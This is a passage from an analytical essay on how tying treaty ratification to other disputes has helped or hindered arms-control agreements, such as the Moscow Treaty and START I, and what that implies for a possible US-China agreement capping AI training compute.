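Linking can also ruin a deal. If B insists that A hand over an island worth 4 to A and only 1 to B, A would lose 2 overall and walk away, and B would lose the water as well. Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, explained more generally that adding an issue can create or enlarge the zone of possible agreement, the range of terms that every party prefers to no deal, but can also shrink or destroy it, or simply help the stronger party. Larger packages are also harder to negotiate, and Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, note that the pioneers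 of linkage theory stressed these transaction costs.

For decades the evidence on whether linkage helps states reach agreement was mostly case studies. Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, combined a database of alliance treaties with new data on failed alliance negotiations, covering Europe from 1860 to 1945. He used matching, which compares otherwise similar negotiations with and without a linkage. Offers to add trade cooperation made agreement more likely, by 36 percentage points in one estimate from this research. Governments made these offers while they were still negotiating, so the result is only weak evidence about withholding ratification of a signed treaty.

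NATO's linkage was more like a trade before the signing in 1999 and more like a veto afterwards. Whether a veto can make the other side carry out its part depends on how much that side still wants the treaty.

### A simple model

A government facing such a condition has to decide whether the treaty is worth the price. Let V be the treaty's value to that government, p the chance that the other side will ratify once it has complied, and C the cost of complying. The government complies only if

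p × V > C

The table works this through in invented units.

| Situation | V | p | p × V | C | Does it comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The treaty is valuable and ratification likely | 100 | 80% | 80 | 60 | Yes |
| The other side's parliament is unreliable | 100 | 50% | 50 | 60 | No |
| The treaty has lost value | 70 | 80% | 56 | 60 | No |
| The treaty has lost value, but others share the cost | 70 | 80% | 56 | 45 | Yes |
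| The treaty has lost more value, and ratification is certain | 50 | 100% | 50 | 60 | No |

The linking side can extract a concession only if the target would lose less than p × V by making it. With p at 80%, that limit is 80 when the treaty is worth 100 to the target, 40 when it is worth 50, and zero when it is worth nothing. If changes in the military situation reduce the treaty's value by 5 units a year, the target will have no reason to comply after five years, even if the condition stays the same. The linking side may not notice, because its own position has not changed.

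Other vetoes reduce p, the chance that complying brings the treaty into force. Suppose a treaty still needs the approval of five doubtful parliaments, each with an 80% chance of voting for it. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all five approve is about 33%, so a state would gain from complying only if it valued the treaty at more than three times what it gave up. Real parliaments influence one another, so the chance would probably be higher.

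Leverage also shrinks if the target can get the treaty's benefits without complying. If the chance of that is q, the condition becomes (p − q) × V > C. With V at 100, p at 80% and q at 30%, complying gains the target only 50, less than the cost of 60.

The model treats each government as a single, calculating actor and leaves out pride. A public demand can raise C, because a leader who gives in will look weak at home. The model also depends on the target's belief about p, which the target may be unable to check until after it has conceded. According to *Exchange and Reciprocity in International Negotiations*, a study that applies exchange theory to diplomacy, the party that moves first in a sequential exchange risks exploitation and so has to trust the other, but governments that trust each other that much have less need for a linkage.

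### Berlin and the Moscow Treaty

West Germany and the Soviet Union signed the Moscow Treaty on 12 August 1970. The treaty opened the way for diplomatic relations and confirmed Europe's existing borders in peacetime, according to CVCE (2011), a research centre on European integration. In return, Chancellor Willy Brandt wanted concessions on West Berlin, which lay 110 miles inside East Germany and depended on roads and railways under communist control. His negotiators would sign only if the Soviets promised to open talks on Berlin, according to Country Studies, a Library of Congress series. His government then made clear it would not ratify the treaty without a satisfactory settlement there. Two months after the signing, TIME's *Diplomacy* described everyone as waiting to see whether the Soviets would keep their word.

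The four powers that had occupied Germany after the war (the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union) signed an agreement on Berlin on 3 September 1971. They disagreed about the city's legal status, so they left it open. In the general provisions, reprinted in the United Nations Treaty Series' *Quadripartite Agreement* (1973), they referred only to "the relevant area" and acted "without prejudice to their legal positions". The practical terms were detailed. For instance, guards would check only the seals and papers of sealed trucks, and would not search ordinary travellers unless there was good reason to suspect misuse of the route.

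West Germany could pay East Germany an annual lump sum instead of individual tolls, and the Soviet Union could open a consulate-general in West Berlin. The agreement would take effect only after the German authorities had settled the details and the four governments had signed a final protocol.

Later that month the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, insisted on "reverse linkage", under which the Berlin agreement would wait for West Germany to ratify the Moscow Treaty, according to the US State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Germany* (1971). Brandt faced strong opposition at home, and Gromyko said Moscow could not be sure that Brandt could get the treaty ratified. Helmut Sonnenfeldt, a White House aide, objected that there could be no "extraneous conditions" on Berlin because the Soviets had negotiated that agreement with the Americans, not the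 Germans. The Soviets were apparently willing to complete the agreement as long as it did not take effect before ratification.

By the end of the year, Secretary of State William Rogers thought the Soviet demand helped the West, according to *Germany and Berlin, 1969–1972*, a volume of State Department documents. He did not explain why, but the demand gave West German deputies a strong reason to vote for the treaty. Kenneth Rush, the American ambassador in Bonn, told President Nixon in January 1972 that one more defection from Brandt's coalition would mean "no Berlin agreement, no European Security Conference, no détente". Brandt then had 250 votes in the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, and needed 249. In February the upper house rejected the treaties with the Soviet Union and Poland by 21 votes to 20.

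The linkage also gave Moscow a reason to help Brandt win. In the spring of 1972 the Soviets pressed East Germany to be more forthcoming in its talks with Bonn, and the communist side issued passes that let West Berliners cross at Easter. Gromyko acknowledged before a Soviet parliamentary committee that he had received a West German letter on the right to reunification, which mattered to the opposition. The opposition leader, Rainer Barzel, told an American diplomat in April that this did not go far enough. He also complained of a Soviet campaign of fear, in which some emissaries had spoken of "hot war".

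Washington attached a condition of its own. In April Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told the Soviets that the president could not urge Bonn to ratify while North Vietnam was attacking the South with Soviet arms. This was partly a pretext, because Kissinger had not wanted to urge ratification anyway. He also told Nixon that he and Rush could "ruin those treaties in one afternoon". They did not try, but an ally with enough influence could evidently have wrecked the arrangement for reasons unrelated to Germany.

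The Bundestag approved the treaties on 17 May 1972, which Steininger's *Ostpolitik* gives as their ratification date. On 3 June the foreign ministers of the four powers signed the final protocol in Berlin, and the Berlin agreement and the Moscow Treaty both took effect that day, less than 22 months after the first signature.

### START I and Ukraine's nuclear weapons

The United States and the Soviet Union signed START I, a treaty to reduce their long-range nuclear weapons, on 31 July 1991, according to Ivanova (2026). The Soviet Union dissolved that December, leaving these weapons in Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. On 23 May 1992 the four countries and the United States signed a protocol in Lisbon that made each of the four a party to START I. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also agreed to transfer their warheads to Russia and to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars most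 states from having nuclear weapons.

Russia's parliament approved START I that November, but Russia would not exchange the ratification documents until Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Belarus and Kazakhstan joined fairly quickly. Ukraine held out until late 1994, according to *Three Years in the Making* (2024), an account by the PIR Center, a Moscow research institute, that draws on a Soviet negotiator's recollections.

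START I was worth little to Ukraine because Ukraine was not in a nuclear arms race with the United States. In the model's terms, V was small, so the threat to withhold the treaty could hardly have persuaded Ukraine by itself. Russia and the United States therefore offered other incentives. According to the Arms Control Association, Ukraine agreed in January 1994 to give up the nuclear weapons on its territory in exchange for security assurances, compensation for the fissile material in them, and financial assistance.

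The leaders completed the exchange in Budapest on 5 December 1994. Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and received written assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain. Clinton's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1994) records the ceremony at which the five parties to START I exchanged their ratification documents, bringing the treaty into force forty months after it was signed. Ukraine announced in 1996 that it had finished transferring the warheads.

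The linkage succeeded in bringing START I into force and removing the weapons. Ukraine did less well over time, because Russia disregarded the assurances when it seized Crimea in 2014. A country that takes an irreversible step in return for money and a promise of future restraint can keep the money, but the other side can later break the promise.

### SALT II and Afghanistan

President Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. The treaty would have limited each side to 2,400 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 by the end of 1981. The Soviets would have had to remove about 270, while the Americans were already below the limit, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks II (SALT II)*.

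Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. On 3 January 1980 Carter asked the Senate majority leader to delay the debate on the SALT II treaty. His spokesman said in a statement published by the White House (1980) that it was "inappropriate at this time" to consider the treaty, though Carter still thought ratification was in the national interest. Carter did not say what Moscow would have to do to revive the treaty, only that he and Congress would assess "Soviet actions and intentions".

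The Soviets had little reason to think that leaving Afghanistan would get them a ratified treaty. *Arms Pact Outlook Called Dim Anyway* (Mohr 1980) reported that, on the day of the announcement, officials and members of Congress said Carter's request was an acknowledgment that the treaty no longer had a chance in the Senate. *Delay on SALT* (Southerland 1980), a Christian Science Monitor report, quoted specialists who doubted that the Senate would approve it that year, if at all. In the model, p was close to zero and C was the loss of a war that Moscow had just started. Carter's request is better understood as a protest, or as an admission that he lacked the votes, than as an attempt to bargain. The Senate never took the treaty up again, and Soviet troops stayed in Afghanistan until 1989.

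The SALT II limits outlasted the ratification debate by several years. Carter announced in 1980 that the United States would comply as long as the Soviet Union did, and Brezhnev made a similar promise. Reagan repeated the American pledge in 1982 and 1985, though by then he was accusing the Soviets of violations. On 26 May 1986, after the treaty's planned term had expired, he said that the United States would no longer base its decisions on the treaty's standards. The Federation of American Scientists, which gives this history, also notes that Reagan expected no appreciable growth in American forces.

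Under this arrangement, Moscow got most of what ratification would have brought and did not have to leave Afghanistan, which undid any leverage the delay might have given Washington. The arrangement was possible because each side could use its own satellites to check the other without needing permission. The CFE Treaty depended much more on data that governments supplied and inspectors they admitted, and Russia could withhold its data and refuse inspectors.

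### What made the difference

Three cases are too few to prove a rule, and they differ in many ways besides how the linkage was designed. For example, West Germany and the Soviet Union both strongly wanted their bargain, and Brezhnev had staked his reputation on the Moscow Treaty. Still, the two successes had several features that SALT II lacked and the Adapted CFE Treaty had only in part.

| | Moscow Treaty and Berlin | START I and Ukraine | SALT II and Afghanistan | Adapted CFE Treaty and the withdrawals |
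|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could the target comply alone? | No; East Germany had to agree on transit | Yes | Yes, at very high cost | In Georgia, yes; in Moldova, Transnistria's leaders resisted |
| Was the condition precise and checkable? | Yes, once the four powers had a text | Yes | No | For weapons, yes; for Gudauta and the peacekeepers, no |
| Did anyone pay? | Yes | Yes | No | In Moldova, for part of the cost |
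| Did the final steps happen together? | Yes, on 3 June 1972 | Yes, on 5 December 1994 | No | No; NATO offered this only in 2007 |
| Could a third party block the deal? | Yes | Yes | No other state could | Yes, any of the other signatories |
| Did the treaty enter into force? | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Ukraine had a clear condition to meet, which was to join a treaty. Carter set no precise condition, and NATO's became vaguer over time. The Prague formula of 2002 referred only to "outstanding" commitments, so Moscow had some reason to suspect that NATO would always find another one, which lowered p.

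The timing of the last steps seems to have mattered a great deal. Gromyko did not trust Brandt to win the ratification vote, and Bonn had at first not trusted Moscow to settle Berlin. They solved this by signing everything and having it all take effect on the same day. NATO instead expected Russia to move first, and by the time the allies offered simultaneous steps in 2007, the adapted treaty was worth much less to Moscow.

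Payment mattered most where the treaty itself offered little, as in Ukraine. The OSCE's fund seems to have had a similar but smaller effect in Moldova, where it helped start the scrapping of heavy weapons. But Russia's troops gave Moscow influence over Moldova's future, and an offer to pay for withdrawal trains did not make up for losing that influence.

Third parties had vetoes in 1972 and 1994, but linkage still worked, probably because a government with influence over the reluctant party wanted the deal. The Soviet Union pressured East Germany, which, according to Brandt's adviser Egon Bahr, would have preferred no agreement. The United States and Russia together pressed Ukraine and paid it. In Transnistria only Russia had such influence, and Moscow did not always use it. The allies had adopted the linkage partly to benefit Georgia and Moldova, so they could hardly press those countries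 to drop it.

In 1971 four governments that disagreed about who had rights in Berlin wrote traffic rules that left the city's status unstated. The talks of 2010 and 2011 broke down partly over how to describe Georgia's borders. The Berlin approach would have been harder to apply in Georgia, because truck inspections can work without settling who has legal authority, while the dispute over the Russian bases was about whose consent made them lawful.

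Russia's Istanbul commitments are useful to compare with one another because NATO members tied the same treaty to all of them. Russia kept its promises on numbers of weapons, which were the most precise and the easiest to carry out alone, but did not finish withdrawing from Moldova. It might have kept the easier promises even without the linkage.

START I also involved a form of linkage that NATO's members did not try. Russia's parliament approved that treaty first, and the government then held back only the exchange of documents. The allies could have put the Adapted CFE Treaty through their parliaments in 2002 or 2003 and withheld the ratification papers from the depositary, the Netherlands, until Russia had completed a written list of withdrawals. They would have kept their veto, and Russia could have seen that they had the votes, which would have raised p while Moscow still valued the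 treaty. The US Senate might have refused, but Moscow would have learned early whether ratification was possible. This approach would have had a better chance in Georgia than in Moldova, where Russia's reasons for staying were stronger.

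## What follows for agreements that limit AI?

An agreement to limit AI would probably cap computing power, because training the most capable systems takes thousands of specialised chips, and inspectors can count chips much as they count tanks. A cap could limit the calculations used to train one system, or the number of chips a state or company holds. States would be tempted to tie such a cap to other disputes, several of which already concern the same chips. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and China controls exports of rare earths, metals needed for magnets and electronics. The two countries have imposed tariffs on each other, and Taiwan, which China claims, makes most of the world's advanced chips. A government could refuse to ratify a cap until the other side gave way on one of these disputes.

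### The United States and China in December 2026

In early December 2026 the United States and China are talking about AI, but they have announced no negotiations on a cap. They held their first AI dialogue in September, during trade talks in the United States. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, led it. China's commerce ministry described the dialogue as part of the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month and agreed to hold the next round in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

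It is not known whether the officials met on 27 November, the reported date of the November round, or what they agreed if they did. The date comes from the Taiwanese newspaper UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, which also placed the preparations under the trade consultations. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the round as due that month. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

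The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent announced that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. It is therefore a weaker promise than Russia's in Istanbul, which thirty governments put in writing. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes an agreement in principle to explore an incident channel, whose scope and operation are still unclear.

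Neither government seems to have publicly made the AI talks conditional on trade or technology, and events in November suggest that neither did so privately. On 16 November the US Commerce Department announced licence requirements for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where Chinese firms could otherwise use them in rented data centres. Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day. Xi still met Trump two days later and called for more coordination on AI safety, and the Chinese account of the meeting did not mention chips.

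There are looser connections between diplomacy and chip controls. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the AI dialogue integral to a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Beijing could later use that phrase to justify linking the dialogue to chips. China Daily's editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) accused Washington of contradicting itself by urging cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports. Trump reportedly put off tougher chip limits before his trip. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* quotes him telling reporters, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there".

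The US-China trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), a report on a German investors' site, lists China's suspended controls on rare earths among the measures that could return that day. It also lists trade, AI rules and Taiwan as expected topics for the presidents' meeting in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

| Dispute | Position in early December 2026 | Connection with the AI talks |
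|---|---|---|
| Chip exports | China may buy chips up to Nvidia's H200, with a licence; new US limits on chips for data centres in five other countries | Chinese complaints, but no stated condition |
| Tariffs | Truce until 10 January 2027; planned cuts on $30 billion of goods each way not final | Same officials and same consultations, but no stated condition |
| Rare earths | Chinese controls suspended until 10 January 2027 | No stated condition |
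| Taiwan | Xi urged the United States to avoid disrupting relations | Raised at the same meeting, but no stated condition |

If the truce collapses, the AI dialogue may stop with it, even though nobody has demanded that, because the same officials conduct both.

### Two proposals from researchers

Researchers have gone much further than governments. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft agreement written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that believes AI far more capable than humans would threaten human survival. It would ban any training run above 10^24 calculations, or a trillion trillion, and require approval and monitoring above a hundredth of that. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24. The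 agreement would also ban keeping chips with more combined computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would begin with a coalition led by the United States and China, the only initial members of its Executive Council, and add as many countries as possible over time. They want few states to have a say over changes, so that the parties can respond quickly. Under the Istanbul rules, by contrast, Iceland could have held up limits on tanks even though it had none. Scher and colleagues would offer reluctant countries security and access to AI infrastructure, and impose economic sanctions if that failed. These are linkages too, but they target third countries, whereas the CFE Treaty ran into trouble over a dispute between its main parties.

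They also make export controls on chips one of the agreement's tools for stopping outsiders, so China would have to help enforce the kind of controls it now objects to when the United States applies them. The agreement would have to settle who may buy what, so the two governments could hardly leave their chip dispute to another forum.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers how a cap should end. He assumes that NATO's members and China have signed one, and looks for precedents in earlier agreements on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment. None of the treaties he surveyed sets criteria for ending the whole agreement. They mainly regulate how a dissatisfied state may leave. He recommends that the cap last for a fixed period and that a new organisation be set up at the start. After that period, the organisation would specify the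 conditions for safe development, and the parties could then raise the cap in stages.

He would also let a state withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He bases the four months on a case in which an outsider starts building a data centre large enough to catch up, since the fastest construction of a leading-edge data centre so far took about that long. His notice period is a little shorter than the CFE Treaty's 150 days.

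According to Finke, a condition for relaxing the cap should above all track whether the risks of AI have really fallen. By that standard a condition about tariffs or Taiwan would be poor, since a state could meet it without making AI any safer. But states could still raise such disputes through a withdrawal clause. In 2007 Russia cited "exceptional circumstances", a phrase in the CFE Treaty, to call a conference on six grievances. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows withdrawal only over events related to the treaty's subject. A similar limit in an AI agreement would probably exclude disputes over tariffs but not over a chip embargo.

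### The cost of unanimity

Suppose that an agreement needs thirty ratifications, as the Adapted CFE Treaty did, that each state is 95% likely to ratify and that their decisions are independent. The chance that all of them do so is

0.95^30 ≈ 0.21

or about 21%. To give the agreement even odds, each state would have to be nearly 98% likely to ratify. Finke's assumed signatories, the 32 members of NATO and China, would all ratify about 18% of the time.

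| Rule for entry into force | Chance, if each state is 95% likely to ratify |
|---|---|
| All thirty states | 21% |
| Any 27 of the thirty | 94% |
| Five named states | 77% |
| Two named states | 90% |
| Two named states and any 20 of the other 28 | 90% |

Governments do not decide independently. NATO's members coordinated their position on the adapted treaty, and none of the 22 that signed it ratified it. If those 22 had made a single decision and the other eight states had each decided alone, with a 95% chance of approval for each decision, the chance of unanimity would have been 63%. Coordination therefore makes unanimity more likely, but if an alliance decides against ratifying, the agreement loses all of its members at once instead of one or two states.

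The chance that a state ratifies can also rise over time, as others ratify and the last holdouts come under pressure, or fall as the agreement ages. The last state to ratify can demand large concessions for its approval, which gives every state some reason to be last. The 21% is useful mainly for showing that an agreement among willing governments can easily fail under a unanimity rule.

### Designing around a dispute

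The obvious remedy is a ratification threshold, under which the agreement could enter into force once the United States, China and, say, twenty other states had ratified it. But each named state would still have a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by 44 named states and is still not in force, in part because the United States and China have not ratified it. A threshold also removes the protection that unanimity gives to weak states. Under such a rule, the other signatories could have brought the Adapted CFE Treaty into force without Georgia and Moldova.

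A cap on AI may be out of date by the time the last parliament votes, so applying it provisionally before ratification would make sense. But a state that already enjoys an agreement's benefits has less reason to ratify it or to meet anyone's conditions. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, observed the SALT II limits for years without ratifying the treaty. Legislators may also resent provisional application. US senators objected in 1996 when President Clinton tried to avoid a two-thirds vote, and the Senate would probably want any provisional application to be brief and to end by a fixed date.

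Governments could also move their other disputes into separate political talks and agree that ratification won't depend on progress there. Washington and Beijing currently do the reverse by preparing the AI dialogue within their trade consultations. One advantage of their approach is that Bessent and He have the authority to exchange concessions. Separate talks can drift, as Russia's talks with Georgia over two bases did for about five years. Members of a parliament could also still consider Taiwan when they vote, whatever the agreement says.

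A state that insists on a condition can at least define it precisely, name who will judge whether the other side has met it, and set an expiry date. Some demands about chips would suit this approach because officials can count export licences, but a demand about Taiwan would be much harder to define. However, the other side can wait for the condition to expire. If NATO's condition had lapsed at the end of 2003, Moscow could have kept its soldiers in Moldova and still received the allies' ratifications. Finke sees a similar problem with a cap that ends on a fixed date, because developers who expected it to lapse could spend the last months preparing to expand.

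Matched steps reduce the risk of going first. Suppose that American chip licences are worth 100 units to China, and that Chinese inspections are worth 100 to the United States. A side that delivers everything before the other begins risks losing 100, but if they divide the exchange into ten equal steps, the most it can lose is 10. But the steps may not be equally reversible. If the exchange broke down, China could send the inspectors home and keep the chips it had received. Ten steps at three months each would also take two and a half years, which is a long time for an agreement on AI.

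Finally, the parties could put inspections and data exchange in a separate agreement with its own entry into force, so that both continued if the cap stalled. NATO lost its inspections in Russia after 2007 partly because they belonged to the treaty that Russia suspended. But under a separate agreement, states would reveal secrets before getting any limits in return. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information, and they expect inspectors to need continuing physical access to the chips at first. Russia also showed that no clause can force a government to admit inspectors.

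Separate verification still seems the most valuable of these choices, because it would remain useful if the cap failed. It may also be the hardest to get. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that the two governments have not explained how they would monitor even their understanding on military AI.

### The case for linkage

These designs assume that the main parties want a cap, but they may not. Finke puts the United States about seven months ahead of China, and Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would give up its lead under their agreement. Trump told reporters in November that "whoever wins SI [super intelligence] wins", according to Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*. A president who believes this will want a lot in return for slowing down. China might ask for chips before letting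 foreign inspectors into its data centres.

Linkage could then be the only way to get either government to sign. A rule against linkage, though meant to protect treaties, would probably have prevented the adapted treaty from being signed in 1999.

This is a strong argument for trading across issues before signature and writing the result into the agreement. It is a weaker argument for holding back ratification afterwards, unless the other side knew of the condition when it signed. West Germany had raised the issue of Berlin before it signed the Moscow Treaty. NATO's foreign ministers first made the withdrawals a condition of ratification a year after the Istanbul summit, and the alliance's leaders did so only at the Prague summit in November 2002, three years after the signing.

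Chips may also become a weaker inducement. Bessent said in November that China was ordering few H200s while it tried to build its own chip industry, though he thought it was probably many years behind. He has an interest in playing down the effect of American restrictions. But if he is right about the orders, a promise of chips will win fewer concessions from Beijing each year, just as the promise of ratification won fewer from Moscow.

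The understanding on military AI is some evidence that countries can agree on AI without first settling their trade disputes, because the presidents reached it three days after a new chip restriction and without any announced concession on trade. But it is unwritten, and neither president has had to give up much for it so far. Agreeing to limit AI training would require them to give up far more.

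### Where the comparison breaks down

The CFE negotiators had to satisfy thirty states, while an AI agreement could start with two. Having fewer parties would make it easier to bring the agreement into force, but also easier for one of them to tie ratification to another dispute. NATO's members took several years to agree on a common condition on behalf of Georgia and Moldova. The United States or China could set one alone and much faster, and the other could respond with its own on tariffs, chips or rare earths. Taiwan would be in a worse position than Georgia was, because China is very unlikely to accept it as a party, so it would have no ratification to withhold.

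The tanks and aircraft belonged to governments, whereas private companies own most of the chips and do most of the training. Companies can rent computing power in other countries, which the American rule of November was meant to restrict. The adapted treaty is a useful model because it set separate ceilings for the equipment a state owned and the equipment on its territory. If a Chinese firm rented chips in Malaysia, the chips could count towards a national ceiling for China and a territorial one for Malaysia. But the companies would not be parties to the agreement, and they would have large sums at stake. Finke expects them to work hard at satisfying any condition for raising the cap, whatever the condition was meant to achieve.

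The greatest difference is that limits on AI would become outdated faster. The 1990 treaty's tank limits still covered the same kind of weapon in 2007, but a compute cap becomes less restrictive over time, because better training methods and data let developers build a more capable system with the same number of calculations.

Suppose, for illustration, that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of ability every eight months. If a model like DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10^24 calculations when the agreement was signed, a model of the same ability would fit under a cap of 10^24 sixteen months later. After eight years, roughly the time between the signing in Istanbul and Russia's suspension, developers would need about one four-thousandth of the original computing power.

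Even a successful linkage could take too long at that pace. The Moscow Treaty took almost 22 months from signature to entry into force, about three times the present American lead over China in AI, and START I took 40. In that time, an outsider could build several data centres if it matched the record construction time of about four months. Scher and colleagues would let the parties change their thresholds during the negotiations or once the agreement was in effect. That would not cover a cap that had been signed but not yet ratified, which would go on loosening while the parties argued about the linked issue.
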